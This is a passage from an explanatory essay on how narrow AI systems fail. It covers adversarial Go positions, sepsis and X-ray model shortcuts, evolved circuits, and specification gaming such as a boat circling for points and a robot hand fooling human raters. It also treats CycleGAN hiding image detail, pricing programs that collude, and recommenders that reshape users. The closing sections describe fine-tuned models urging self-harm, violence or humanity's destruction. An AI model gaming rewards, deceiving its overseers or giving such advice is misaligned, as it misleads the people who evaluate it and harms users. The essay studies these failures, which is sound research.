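These results challenge the testing premise, the claim that testers can check a narrow system on most of the inputs it will meet. The premise holds for KataGo if "most" means most ordinary games. Enthusiasts and professionals had used it since 2019, apparently without anyone exploiting the weakness. But an opponent who can choose the inputs can keep returning to the few that testers missed.

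### A sepsis model in other hospitals

A medical prediction tool's inputs can change without an attack, because patients, equipment and record-keeping differ between hospitals. A tool that works where its developers tested it may work less well elsewhere.

The Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used narrow system, uses a patient's electronic record to estimate the risk of sepsis and warn staff. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Researchers usually judge such models by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it. The AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

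Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model at three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three outside studies with 922,754 cases and found an AUROC of 0.65. This means that when one patient with sepsis is compared with one without, the model gives the higher score to the patient without sepsis about a third of the time. Results also differ widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

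Distribution shift could plausibly explain much of the gap, but the studies also differ in method. The model updates its score throughout a patient's stay, and researchers can judge either every prediction or only the patient's highest score. Not every model does much worse outside the developer's tests. The same meta-analysis found an AUROC of 0.70 for Epic's model of unplanned readmissions, compared with Epic's own 0.73.

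Epic has since released a second version of the sepsis model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four large US health systems and found AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92. This is a substantial improvement over the first version, though the two versions' results come from different hospitals. Performance still varied a lot between institutions. The model also produced many alerts, and most were probably false, since the study describes the share of alerts that were correct (the positive predictive value) as low.

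A model can rank patients well and still give mostly false alarms, because sepsis is uncommon. The share of correct alerts is

*s p* / [*s p* + *f*(1 − *p*)]

where *p* is the proportion of patients with sepsis, *s* is the share of those patients who trigger an alert, and *f* is the share of other patients who trigger one. Take an invented model with *s* = 80% and *f* = 15%. If 5% of patients have sepsis, about 22% of its alerts are correct. In a hospital where only 2% have sepsis, the figure falls to about 10%, although the model treats each kind of patient exactly as before. This is label shift, a change in the mix of correct answers, and staff who receive nine false alarms for every real one may stop responding.

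The validation study therefore recommends that each hospital test the model on its own patients, plan how staff will handle false positives, and find ways to silence unnecessary alerts. Hospitals would still need to do this work if the model improved.

### X-ray classifiers that recognise the scanner

Image classifiers have a problem much like CoinRun's, called shortcut learning. A network trained to detect a disease may rely on a feature that goes along with the right answer in the training data but has nothing to do with the disease. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* found that, within a single hospital, networks could tell with 100% accuracy whether a portable chest X-ray came from the emergency department or an inpatient ward, which gave them a clear opportunity to learn such a shortcut. The two departments had scanners from different manufacturers,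 and the emergency department's images were stored with inverted colours and distinctive text labels. The researchers noticed these differences only when they inspected the images by hand.

Pneumonia was also much more common in one department than in the other. A network could therefore improve its predictions by recognising the scanner, just as the CoinRun network could earn its reward by moving right. Testing on holdout images from the same hospital would not reveal the shortcut, because the scanner and pneumonia are correlated in those images too. If the hospital swapped its scanners, the predictions could get worse even if the patients stayed the same.

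A more extreme case arose during the COVID-19 pandemic, when many developers took X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of uninfected patients from another. Models could then use any difference between the collections to predict the diagnosis. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* found that models built this way owed most of their performance to shortcuts. Even tests on outside data may fail to reveal the problem, since the same shortcut can work there. For example, if another hospital also scans its infected patients on a separate machine, a model that can tell which machine was used will appear to detect the disease.

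Some shortcuts are too subtle to find by looking for stray labels. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) showed that an image's contrast and sharpness, which depend on the scanner and its settings, can act as shortcuts. They proposed training separate "detective" models to check for such shortcuts. Other researchers have tried to change what the classifier learns. *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* describes one method that adds records of where radiologists looked and another that uses a causal model to reduce misleading associations. The paper still treats shortcut learning as a major concern.

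The X-ray classifier failed for the same reason as the CoinRun agent. Two rules gave the same answers in training, and the network learned one that the developers did not intend. Saying that the classifier has the wrong goal would be a stretch, because it does not pursue anything. Langosco and colleagues note that skill and goals are hard to separate in systems that only label data.

### Failure through the normal interface

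Each of these systems did only what its interface allowed. KataGo placed stones, the CoinRun network pressed game controls, and the medical models produced scores and labels. Their errors also required no knowledge of their operators, so they are real examples of the ordinary errors that the knowledge and action premises do not rule out.

Tighter limits on access would not have helped either, because the damage comes from people relying on a wrong output. With KataGo, the result is usually a lost game, but a hospital that relies on a poor sepsis score may treat a patient too late. Of the outside controls that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, audits and monitoring are the relevant ones here, provided they compare the outputs with what happened. Checking that a system behaves normally is not enough, since the CoinRun character ran, jumped and dodged exactly as it had in training.

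A narrow task makes such a comparison easier because people can tell where the coin was, whether the ring was safe and, usually, whether the patient had sepsis. Once someone suspects a particular weakness, they can build a test for it.

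## Unintended methods and side effects within a narrow task

Unlike goal misgeneralisation, specification gaming and side effects can occur under the very conditions in which developers trained a system.

### A circuit that picked up radio signals

Bird and Layzell (2002), in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, describe an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate. Oscillators normally get their timing from a capacitor, but the researchers supplied only ten transistors and a board of programmable switches that could connect them in any combination. A computer set the switches to build each candidate circuit, measured its output, and combined the better designs to make the next generation. The target was 25,000 cycles per second. For any frequency above 60 cycles per second, the score was

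*a* + *k* × (*f*min / *f*max) × (*f*target − |*f*target − *f*|)

where *a* is the strength of the output, *k* is a constant, *f* is the average frequency over 20 measurements, and *f*min and *f*max are the lowest and highest of them. The second part rewards a steady output near the target. The first part rewards any strong output, even noise. Layzell had found it necessary because transistors almost never oscillate by chance, so evolution needed some easier achievement to start from.

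Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They were amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory, with the metal tracks on the circuit board acting as an aerial. The signals looked steady enough to score well because each measurement period lasted only two thousandths of a second.

Some of the successful oscillators depended on the laboratory too, and stopped when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. In earlier experiments, circuits had worked only while the oscilloscope measuring them was plugged in, because current flowed through it to earth.

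The search only compared scores, so a signal from a nearby computer was as good as one that the transistors produced. The researchers had wanted the timing to come from the transistors, but the formula did not require this. Bird and Layzell concluded that this kind of evolution may exploit any physical property that affects a circuit's behaviour. They also argued that a simulation could not have produced the radio, since programmers simulate only the influences they think relevant.

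The radio did no harm, mainly because nothing depended on its only output, a voltage sent to the measuring equipment. The researchers also examined that output directly instead of trusting the score, and the radio would have been useless away from the computers whose signals it received. The limits on its output therefore worked, but they did not stop it from using an unexpected input.

### Flawed rewards and loose environments

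Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 such surprises from the work of more than 100 researchers in *AI Finds A Way*. They trace specification gaming to two overlapping causes. The reward may be a poor measure of what the designers want, and the environment may permit something they assumed was impossible. The radio depended on both causes, because the reward was for noise and the room was full of radio signals.

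The boat-racing game CoastRunners provides an example of the first cause. OpenAI researchers rewarded a system for its score, assuming that this would reflect progress in the race. The system found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way, yet it scored about 20% more on average than human players. The combat game StarCraft II provides an example of the second cause. Systems that were supposed to learn to command troops learned to leave the area they controlled, at which point the game's built-in program took over and fought competently for them.

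The problem also occurs outside games and reinforcement learning, as in CycleGAN, a method for converting images from one style to another. Researchers trained it to turn aerial photographs into maps and then turn the maps back into the original photographs. A map contains far less detail than a photograph, so accurate reconstruction should have been impossible. The network encoded the missing detail in the map as a pattern too faint for people to see. In one case, it restored the black dots on a white roof from a patch of the map that looked plain grey.

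Another case bears on the knowledge premise, the claim that a narrow system knows too little about its operators to deceive them. Researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp objects, using the judgements of people who watched video clips. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on screen. Nothing suggests that the system had any concept of a viewer. People gave better ratings to movements that happened to look right, and training reinforced those movements. A system whose reward depends on people's approval can therefore learn to mislead them without having a model of them. The researchers fixed the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

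Dharna and colleagues conclude that a system will go outside its intended limits whenever that helps it achieve its goal. This seems too strong, because half of Layzell's runs produced the oscillator he wanted. They also chose their cases for being surprising, so their collection can't be used to estimate how common such behaviour is. Still, most of these designers discovered the unintended method only by watching the system, because its score looked excellent.

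### How a pricing program learns

Shops and petrol stations increasingly let software set their prices. A pricing program has a narrow task and a simple output, but its behavior also depends on the programs it competes with.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, studied pricing programs that use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each program keeps a table with a row for each situation and a column for each action. In their main experiment, the situation is the pair of prices that two competing firms charged in the previous period, and the action is the program's next price. With 15 possible prices, the table has 225 rows and 15 columns, or 3,375 cells. Each cell holds an estimate, *Q*, of the total profit that will follow from charging that price in that situation, with later profits counting slightly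 less.

After each period, the program updates one cell:

new *Q* = (1 − α) × old *Q* + α × (profit + δ × best *Q* in the next situation)

The learning rate α determines how much weight the latest experience gets, and δ determines how much the future counts. Suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.95 and the old estimate is 5. If the firm earns 0.3 and the best estimate in the next situation is 5.2, the latest experience gives a value of 0.3 + 0.95 × 5.2 = 5.24, and the estimate rises 15% of the way from 5 to 5.24, to 5.036. At first, the program picks prices at random to fill in the table. Over time, it increasingly picks the price with the highest estimate.

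Nothing in the table represents an agreement, a rival's intentions or the customers. The two programs could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate.

### Prices above the competitive level

Each product in the simulation cost 1 to make. If both firms had chosen the best price for a single period, they would have charged about 1.47, and a monopolist selling both products would have charged about 1.92. Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome by the profit gain:

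Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A profit gain of 0% means full competition, and 100% means the firms earn as much as a monopolist. The researchers tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and amount of experimentation, running 1,000 simulations for each. The average profit gain was between 70% and 90% for every combination. They then took one representative combination and changed the market or the programs in other ways.

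| Change | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| None (two identical firms) | 85% |
| Three firms | 64% |
| Four firms | 56% |
| One firm's costs are half the other's | 76% |
| Large random swings in demand | 70% |
| A firm enters and leaves at random | Under 60% |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 70% |
| Future profits count for little (δ = 0.35) | 16% |

Rounding alone could produce a gain close to the last figure, because the exact competitive price was not among the available prices, and charging the next one up would give a gain of about 12%.

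Economists define collusion as a scheme in which firms reward each other for high prices and punish price cuts, so that cutting is unprofitable. High prices alone are not enough to show collusion, because they could also come from programs that have failed to learn that a lower price would be more profitable. To look for such a scheme, Calvano and colleagues waited until the prices had settled, forced one program to cut its price for a single period, and then let both programs set prices as they had learned to.

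When both programs had been charging 1.78, for example, and one cut its price, the other cut its own to about 1.54. The first program kept its price low as well, and both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The first program lost 3–4% of its long-run profit on average, and more than 95% of such cuts across the simulations were unprofitable. Harsher responses were strongly correlated with a larger profit gain, and programs with no memory of past prices, which could not punish a price cut, earned only slightly more than the competitive profit. Calvano and colleagues took these results as evidence of genuine collusion.

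### Petrol stations in Germany

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. The stations did not announce that they had adopted it, so Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station set its prices. According to Clark and Ershov (2023), in an article with the same title, the researchers measured how often a station changed its prices, how quickly it reacted to competitors, and how strongly it responded to oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures changed abruptly within four weeks. About 20% of stations qualified, mostly in the summer of 2017.

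Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect profits. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted it in place of each station's own decision. They reasoned that a brand's headquarters may subsidise adoption for reasons unrelated to one station's local market.

By this method, adopting the software raised margins by roughly 15% overall, but stations without local competitors saw no increase. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it, in which case the increase was almost 40%. An earlier working paper by Assad put the overall increase at 9% and the increase in two-station areas at 28%, so the size of the increase is less certain than its pattern. The pattern is good evidence that the software weakened competition, because software that only predicted demand better should also have helped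 stations with no competitors.

Where every station in an area had adopted pricing algorithms, stations also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. This resembles the punishment in the simulations. But nobody outside the companies knew which algorithms the stations used, and Harrington (2024) notes that one vendor's software was widely adopted in Germany. If neighbouring stations bought the same product, the vendor's design or its access to all their data might explain the higher margins, even if no program had learned to collude. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anti-competitive behaviour by any of the companies.

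### Long training and special settings

In a typical experiment, the simulated programs' behaviour settled after 850,000 periods, or about 97 years for a firm that changed its prices every hour, whereas margins in Germany rose within a couple of years. But prices in the simulations began to rise well before training ended, and firms could train their programs in simulated markets first. A program trained that way may be poorly prepared for its real competitors, however. When Calvano and colleagues paired each program with one from a different simulation, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. As the programs continued learning, it recovered almost to its former level in less than a tenth of the original time.

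Other objections concern the realism of the simulations. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) points out that simulated programs can experiment without losing real money, whereas a firm would lose a lot by charging random prices. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) finds little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices. The high prices may also depend on how the programs experiment. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) cites work in which competitive prices returned once experimentation favoured low prices, and *Learning to Charge More* (2025) cites researchers who blame the high prices on imperfect experimentation rather than sophisticated strategy.

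Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, answered part of the objection about time by using a more modern algorithm. Q-learning treats each price as unrelated to the others, so what it learns about charging 1.70 doesn't help it judge 1.71. Frick's programs used neural networks that also update their estimates for nearby prices. They could settle on high prices within about 50,000 periods, or roughly six years of hourly changes. In 36% of tests, the other program's response made a one-period price cut unprofitable. In the rest, the gain from cutting was typically only hundredths of a percent. Six years is still a long time to wait for a pricing program to become profitable, and Frick kept the same simplified market.

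The most serious challenge concerns the punishment itself. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning programs in the same market. Prices again settled about two thirds of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, and a forced price cut again led the other program to cut its price before both recovered. The researchers then stopped all learning and ran further tests:

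- They forced one program to *raise* its price for one period. The other program cut its price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, much as it did after a price cut.
- They checked what happened from every possible pair of starting prices. In 914 pairs of programs, all 225 starting points led back to the same prices or the same cycle of prices, so a return to high prices would follow any disturbance.
- They matched programs from different pairs. Prices fell to 13% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.
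- They calculated the best possible long-run strategy against each program's partner. It would have earned 17.5% more on average than what the program was doing.

The first of these results is not decisive, because a punishment scheme could respond to any departure from the usual prices. The last is more damaging, because although one-period price cuts were unprofitable in 92% of pairs, as Calvano and colleagues had found, a better-planned departure was usually profitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that prices stay high because the programs stop experimenting before they find these profitable departures. The same doubt applies to Frick's result, which also concerns one-period cuts.

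Calvano and colleagues had reported that an opponent could gain very little by exploiting trained programs, so the two papers seem to conflict. Differences in training explain part of the gap. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five pairs until they met Calvano and colleagues' standard for stable behaviour, the opponent's available gain fell to 10.4%. Five pairs is a small sample, but a gain of that size is still hard to reconcile with effective deterrence.

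It makes little difference to customers whether the programs punish each other or have merely stopped looking for better prices, but it matters more to regulators. Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities could test pricing algorithms in simulated markets and flag those that punish price cuts. If the 2026 results are right, regulators using such a test could mistake an automatic return to familiar prices for a strategy. They could also miss the problem if they paired a program with an unfamiliar competitor.

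### Recommendation systems that change their users

A pricing program affects its customers' spending, while a system that recommends news or videos may affect its users' interests. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers a recommender judged by how accurately it predicts what people will click. It can improve its score by making better predictions or by making people more predictable. For example, inflammatory articles might drive away moderate readers and leave an audience with extreme and consistent tastes. They might also change the tastes of those who stay. A recommender rewarded for clicks or viewing time could similarly gain by making its users more interested in whatever it can supply.

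Krueger and colleagues call a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs "auto-induced distributional shift". Such a shift can be desirable, as when a collision warning prevents the crash it predicted. In their terms, an incentive to cause a shift is present if the shift would improve the system's performance, and hidden if the system would not learn to cause it even with unlimited training. The incentive to change users often stays hidden because the learning algorithm uses only the immediate result of each recommendation and does not account for its effect on what users do later.

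Krueger and colleagues built very simple tests to find out when a hidden incentive affects a program's behavior. In one, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers that are both zero on average, so predicting zero for each minimizes the average squared error in the current round. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes perfectly predictable in the next round. Predicting just above 0.5 adds about 0.5² = 0.25 to the average squared error now and removes σ², the variance of the other number, from the next error. If σ² is greater than 0.25, this lowers the total error in the long run.

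Ordinary training, which corrects only the current error, led to honest predictions. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs several learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best. Many learners began to make the dishonest prediction, although the measure of error had not changed. Population-based training compares learners after many rounds, so it favours those whose earlier predictions made later rounds easier.

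Krueger and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulated news service. Recommenders with population-based training changed users' interests earlier, faster and further than those without it, and changed the user base more for the same performance. The researchers also tried moving learners between copies of the environment so that no learner would benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

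These results are about learning algorithms, not people, because the researchers programmed the simulated users to change their interests. The experiments measured only whether some training methods exploited those changes more than others. For real people, the paper cites a finding that seeing a fake news story makes it seem more accurate later. That finding supports one step in the argument, that content can change its audience, but it does not show that any real recommender has learned to choose content for that purpose.

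Measuring this on a real platform would be harder than measuring petrol margins. People's interests change for many reasons, and users who seek out extreme material will receive more of it even from a recommender that has no effect on them. Researchers would need to assign similar users at random to different recommenders and follow their interests over time. A clear difference would show only that the recommender changed people. To show that training had favoured the change, researchers would also have to compare a system that could benefit from the change with one that could not.

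### Limits on outputs and limits on effects

The number of possible outputs a system has is a poor guide to how much it can affect, which depends on what people connect it to. The pricing programs had 15 possible outputs, far fewer than the 4,032 moves available to a chess engine, but every price affects what customers pay, while a chess move affects only the game.

Security measures that restrict a system's outputs and access, such as least privilege, would have done little here, because a pricing program needs to see its rival's prices and set its own, and a recommender needs to choose what users see. A firm could cap its prices, but it would need to know the competitive price, which changes with costs and demand. Testing each pricing program separately would not help either, because the effect comes from two programs together. In Germany, margins in small markets did not rise when only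 some of the stations adopted the software.

Someone has to measure a program's effects to limit them, and the operator may have no reason to. The boat's developers wanted it to race and could see that it wasn't. But a firm whose pricing program overcharges customers earns higher profits, which is what it wanted, so from the firm's point of view the program may not have gamed its objective. Customers and regulators are best placed to object, but customers cannot see how the program works, and a regulator would need access to price records like those in Germany.

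Developers can also make a system short-sighted, so that training rewards it less for causing lasting effects. In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, programs that gave little weight to future profits charged nearly competitive prices. But Krueger and colleagues' tests show that a short-sighted learning algorithm is not enough if something else selects for long-term results. A company that runs several versions of a recommender and keeps whichever has the most clicks after three months may be selecting for long-term results as population-based training does, even if each version optimizes only for the next click.

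## What happens when a general model is given narrow extra training

Many products sold for a single purpose are fine-tuned general models, unlike a pricing program, which can only set prices. Experiments since 2025 have shown that fine-tuning a model on a few thousand narrow examples can change its behaviour on subjects that don't appear in the examples. A company that fine-tunes a model on a shop's past replies to customers might therefore also change how the model behaves on unrelated subjects.

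### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, and *Nature* published their study in January 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and argued for wiping out humanity. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, meaning broad harmful behaviour in a general model after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples.

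A company that tested this model only on programming requests held back from training would have missed the problem. It would have seen the model write insecure code, like the code in its training data.

The most informative control used the same flawed code, but the user asked for it as material for a security course. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that the broad misalignment then largely disappeared. The flawed code alone therefore cannot explain the effect. The two sets of examples differed in what they implied about the intentions of whoever wrote the answers.

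The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions that the researchers fixed in advance. The second figure is fairer because the researchers picked the eight questions after seeing the results. Neither figure estimates how often an ordinary user would get a harmful reply, since many of the questions make one more likely, for example by asking what the model would do as ruler of the world.

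### Other data and other models

OpenAI researchers Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) soon reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* by fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects. Every set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, and none of the matching sets of correct answers did. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than blatant ones.

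The wrong answers came from a language model that the researchers had told to be wrong, so fine-tuning might have copied that model's character. To test this, Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, another OpenAI model, with reinforcement learning. The model wrote its own answers and received a higher reward for inaccurate ones. It also became broadly misaligned, even though a reward, which is a single number, contains far less information than a written answer.

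A company could cause the same problem by accident if its training data contained enough errors. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was wrong, but for code, 75% of the examples had to be bad.

Insecure code has a much weaker effect on most other models. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and, separately, on secure code. Another language model scored the models' completions of 240 neutral sentences for alignment from 0 to 10. The table shows how much lower the scores were after training on insecure code, in each of two training runs.

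| Model | Weights (billions) | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |
| Seven others | 4–120 | No effect | No effect |

Only two models showed the effect in both runs. GPT-4o did too, with a difference of 2.38. Subtracting the secure-code score matters because any fine-tuning can weaken a model's earlier safety training.

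Bad medical advice had a much stronger effect, misaligning all 12 models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on it. They think this is partly because advice that endangers patients is already close to test questions about harm and safety. Larger models were more susceptible to both kinds of data.

### Characters learned in pre-training

The leading explanation is that fine-tuning brings out a character the model could already imitate. Pre-training text includes writing by criminals, bullies and satirists as well as helpful experts, and a model has to represent who is speaking to predict all this text well. An answer with a hidden security flaw is more likely to come from a malicious or careless speaker. Strengthening the representation of such a speaker therefore helps the model predict the training answers, but the same speaker would also give bad answers about money or politics. Requesting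 the flawed code for a security course weakens this inference because a student has a harmless reason for wanting it.

Wang and colleagues looked for such characters with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into separate features, here 2.1 million. They picked out 1,000 features that had become more active after fine-tuning on bad data, then steered the model with each one by adding its direction to the activations while the model ran. The feature with the strongest effect, which they named "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several other strong features concerned sarcasm.

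After training on bad answers, o3-mini sometimes described itself as playing another character, such as a "bad boy persona", in the reasoning it wrote before answering.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced similar features in four open models back to web documents, many of them stories about villains and domination. Steering with a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. Fine-tuning on the human-written documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers based on the same content did. This may be because a model can learn to continue a story about a villain without acting like one when it answers users.

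### Removing and adding the character

If a character that exists before fine-tuning causes misalignment, removing that character should prevent misalignment, and adding it should be enough to produce misalignment. Nadaf tested both predictions in July 2026 on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a general model with 14 billion weights.

Nadaf looked for the character by giving the unmodified model identical replies under two descriptions of the speaker, one dangerously reckless and the other cautious. Because the words were the same, differences in the activations reflected the description of the speaker. For each of four subjects, including code, Nadaf summarised these differences as four directions in a 5,120-dimensional space. The directions for different subjects overlapped about 657 times as much as random ones would.

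Together, such directions span what mathematicians call a subspace. Removing it from an activation vector *h* gives

*h*′ = *h* − *UU*ᵀ*h*

where the columns of *U* are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace. In two dimensions, for example, removing the horizontal direction from (3, 4) leaves (0, 4).

Nadaf removed the persona subspace throughout fine-tuning on bad advice, and broad misalignment fell from 27.7% of answers to 0.0%. Removing a random subspace of the same dimension left it at 27.5%. Adding the persona subspace to the original model, which had not been trained on bad advice, produced more misalignment as the amount added increased, up to 45.4%. At least 98% of the answers were still coherent, and random additions of the same size produced no misalignment.

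A third experiment removed the subspace from the gradients, which training uses to adjust the weights, instead of from the activations. Misalignment barely changed, at 26.6% compared with 26.7%. Other weight changes can evidently still activate the character even when the weights can't change in those directions.

The addition experiment is more convincing than the removal experiment, because removing the subspace also eliminated the bad advice that the model was supposed to learn. The removal may therefore have prevented the model from portraying any bad adviser. When Nadaf removed the subspace only after fine-tuning, misalignment fell by just 36%, so the character may not be the only cause of harmful answers.

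The security-course control also gave a less clear result in this model. The first training step on insecure code moved the model slightly further towards misaligned answers than a first step on the same code with an educational purpose. But after full training, versions of the model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time, while those trained on the educational data did so 4.5–8.0% of the time. The study therefore supports the idea of a shared character better than the claim that the model infers bad intent from insecure code.

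### A challenge to the persona account

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the effect is ordinary generalisation from the training data. They measured how far a test prompt was from the fine-tuning data with

distance = 1 − cos(*a*, μ)

where *a* is the original model's activation for the prompt and μ is its average activation for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, nearby prompts produced more harmful answers than distant ones. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data, where −1 would mean a perfect inverse ordering. This correlation describes averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, so it says less about any single prompt.

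The format of the data also affected misalignment, which fell by 52.5% on average when Li and colleagues rewrote the same content to switch between advice and code. They also found that the directions associated with misalignment did not always transfer between datasets. One model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction reduced this to 1.30%, but removing the direction found in a version trained on insecure code raised it to 15.28%.

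These results are evidence against the idea that fine-tuning creates a single evil character that answers every kind of question. Models that Li and colleagues simply told to be evil showed no consistent link between harmfulness and distance. But the results seem compatible with a weaker persona account, in which fine-tuning strengthens a character mainly in contexts that resemble the training data. On that view, a shop's AI assistant trained on dishonest replies about refunds would be more likely to mislead customers about warranties than to praise dictators.

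### Why training finds the broad solution

The insecure-code training data fit at least two rules, "write insecure code" and "be harmful", just as the levels in CoinRun fitted both "get the coin" and "move right". Anna Soligo and colleagues argued that the broad rule is easier to learn. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, summarise the argument as saying that the broad rule is more efficient and more stable. A model that can already portray a harmful speaker only needs to do so more often, whereas the narrow rule requires it to be harmful on one subject and to recognise when that subject ends, which the training examples give it no practice at doing.

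In June 2026, Zhang and colleagues looked for training methods that would find a narrower solution, meaning one that learns the training data at least as well as another but behaves better elsewhere. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on risky financial advice and varied how the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights, rose and fell during training. On test sets of 200 or more questions, the largest such advantage of one run over another was only about 4 points out of 100. In most of their experiments with other models and data, harmfulness also rose as the model fitted the training data more closely.

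This supports the argument but does not rule out a narrow solution. The search covered one model, one dataset and one aspect of training, and none of the runs included examples of good behaviour on other subjects.

Schreiber and Goldstein describe a different sequence, in which a model first learns to write insecure code and becomes misaligned only with further training. DeepSeek-V3.1, for instance, had learned at least 93% of the task by step 8 of 40, before any significant misalignment appeared. However, they counted a model as safe until its score differed significantly from the secure-code version's, so small changes could have begun earlier. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the data was bad, while their misalignment test still showed 0%.

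### Judges, thresholds and lost abilities

Most studies ask a language model to rate each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer usually counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored the same answers with different judges and slightly different rules, for example on whether a score exactly on a threshold counts. The misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, so a gap of a few percentage points between two studies may be due only to differences in scoring.

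The results also depend on the choice of questions. Zhang and colleagues found harmlessness scores ranging from 73 to 99 out of 100 across questions, and many studies use fewer than 50 questions.

Fine-tuning can also make a model forget earlier training, including safety training, and this may explain some apparent misalignment even when the model hasn't learned a harmful character. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on harmless but odd data. Of its coherent answers, 5.88% were misaligned after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences and 4.52% after training on scatological material. Researchers who find similar rates after training a model on bad advice therefore need a comparison with harmless data before they can attribute the misalignment to the advice being bad.

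### Eight behaviours instead of one rate

Domingues and colleagues designed a benchmark called EMERGE to deal with these problems. It has 3,202 test items covering eight behaviours: deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), hallucination, discrimination, abuse, hostility to humans, dangerous content, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They removed items on the same subject as the fine-tuning data, such as requests for malware when the model was trained on insecure code.

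For each behaviour, the benchmark compares the rate *r* before fine-tuning with the rate *r*′ afterwards:

Δ = (*r*′ − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

Δ measures how much a model worsened as a fraction of how much it could have worsened. A model whose rate of deceptive answers rises from 60% to 70% therefore has Δ = 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. Separate tests of knowledge, arithmetic and instruction-following check whether the model has also lost ability. The table gives averages over 13 fine-tuning datasets.

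| Model | Average Δ, all behaviours | Δ for deception | Change in ability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | −5.9 |
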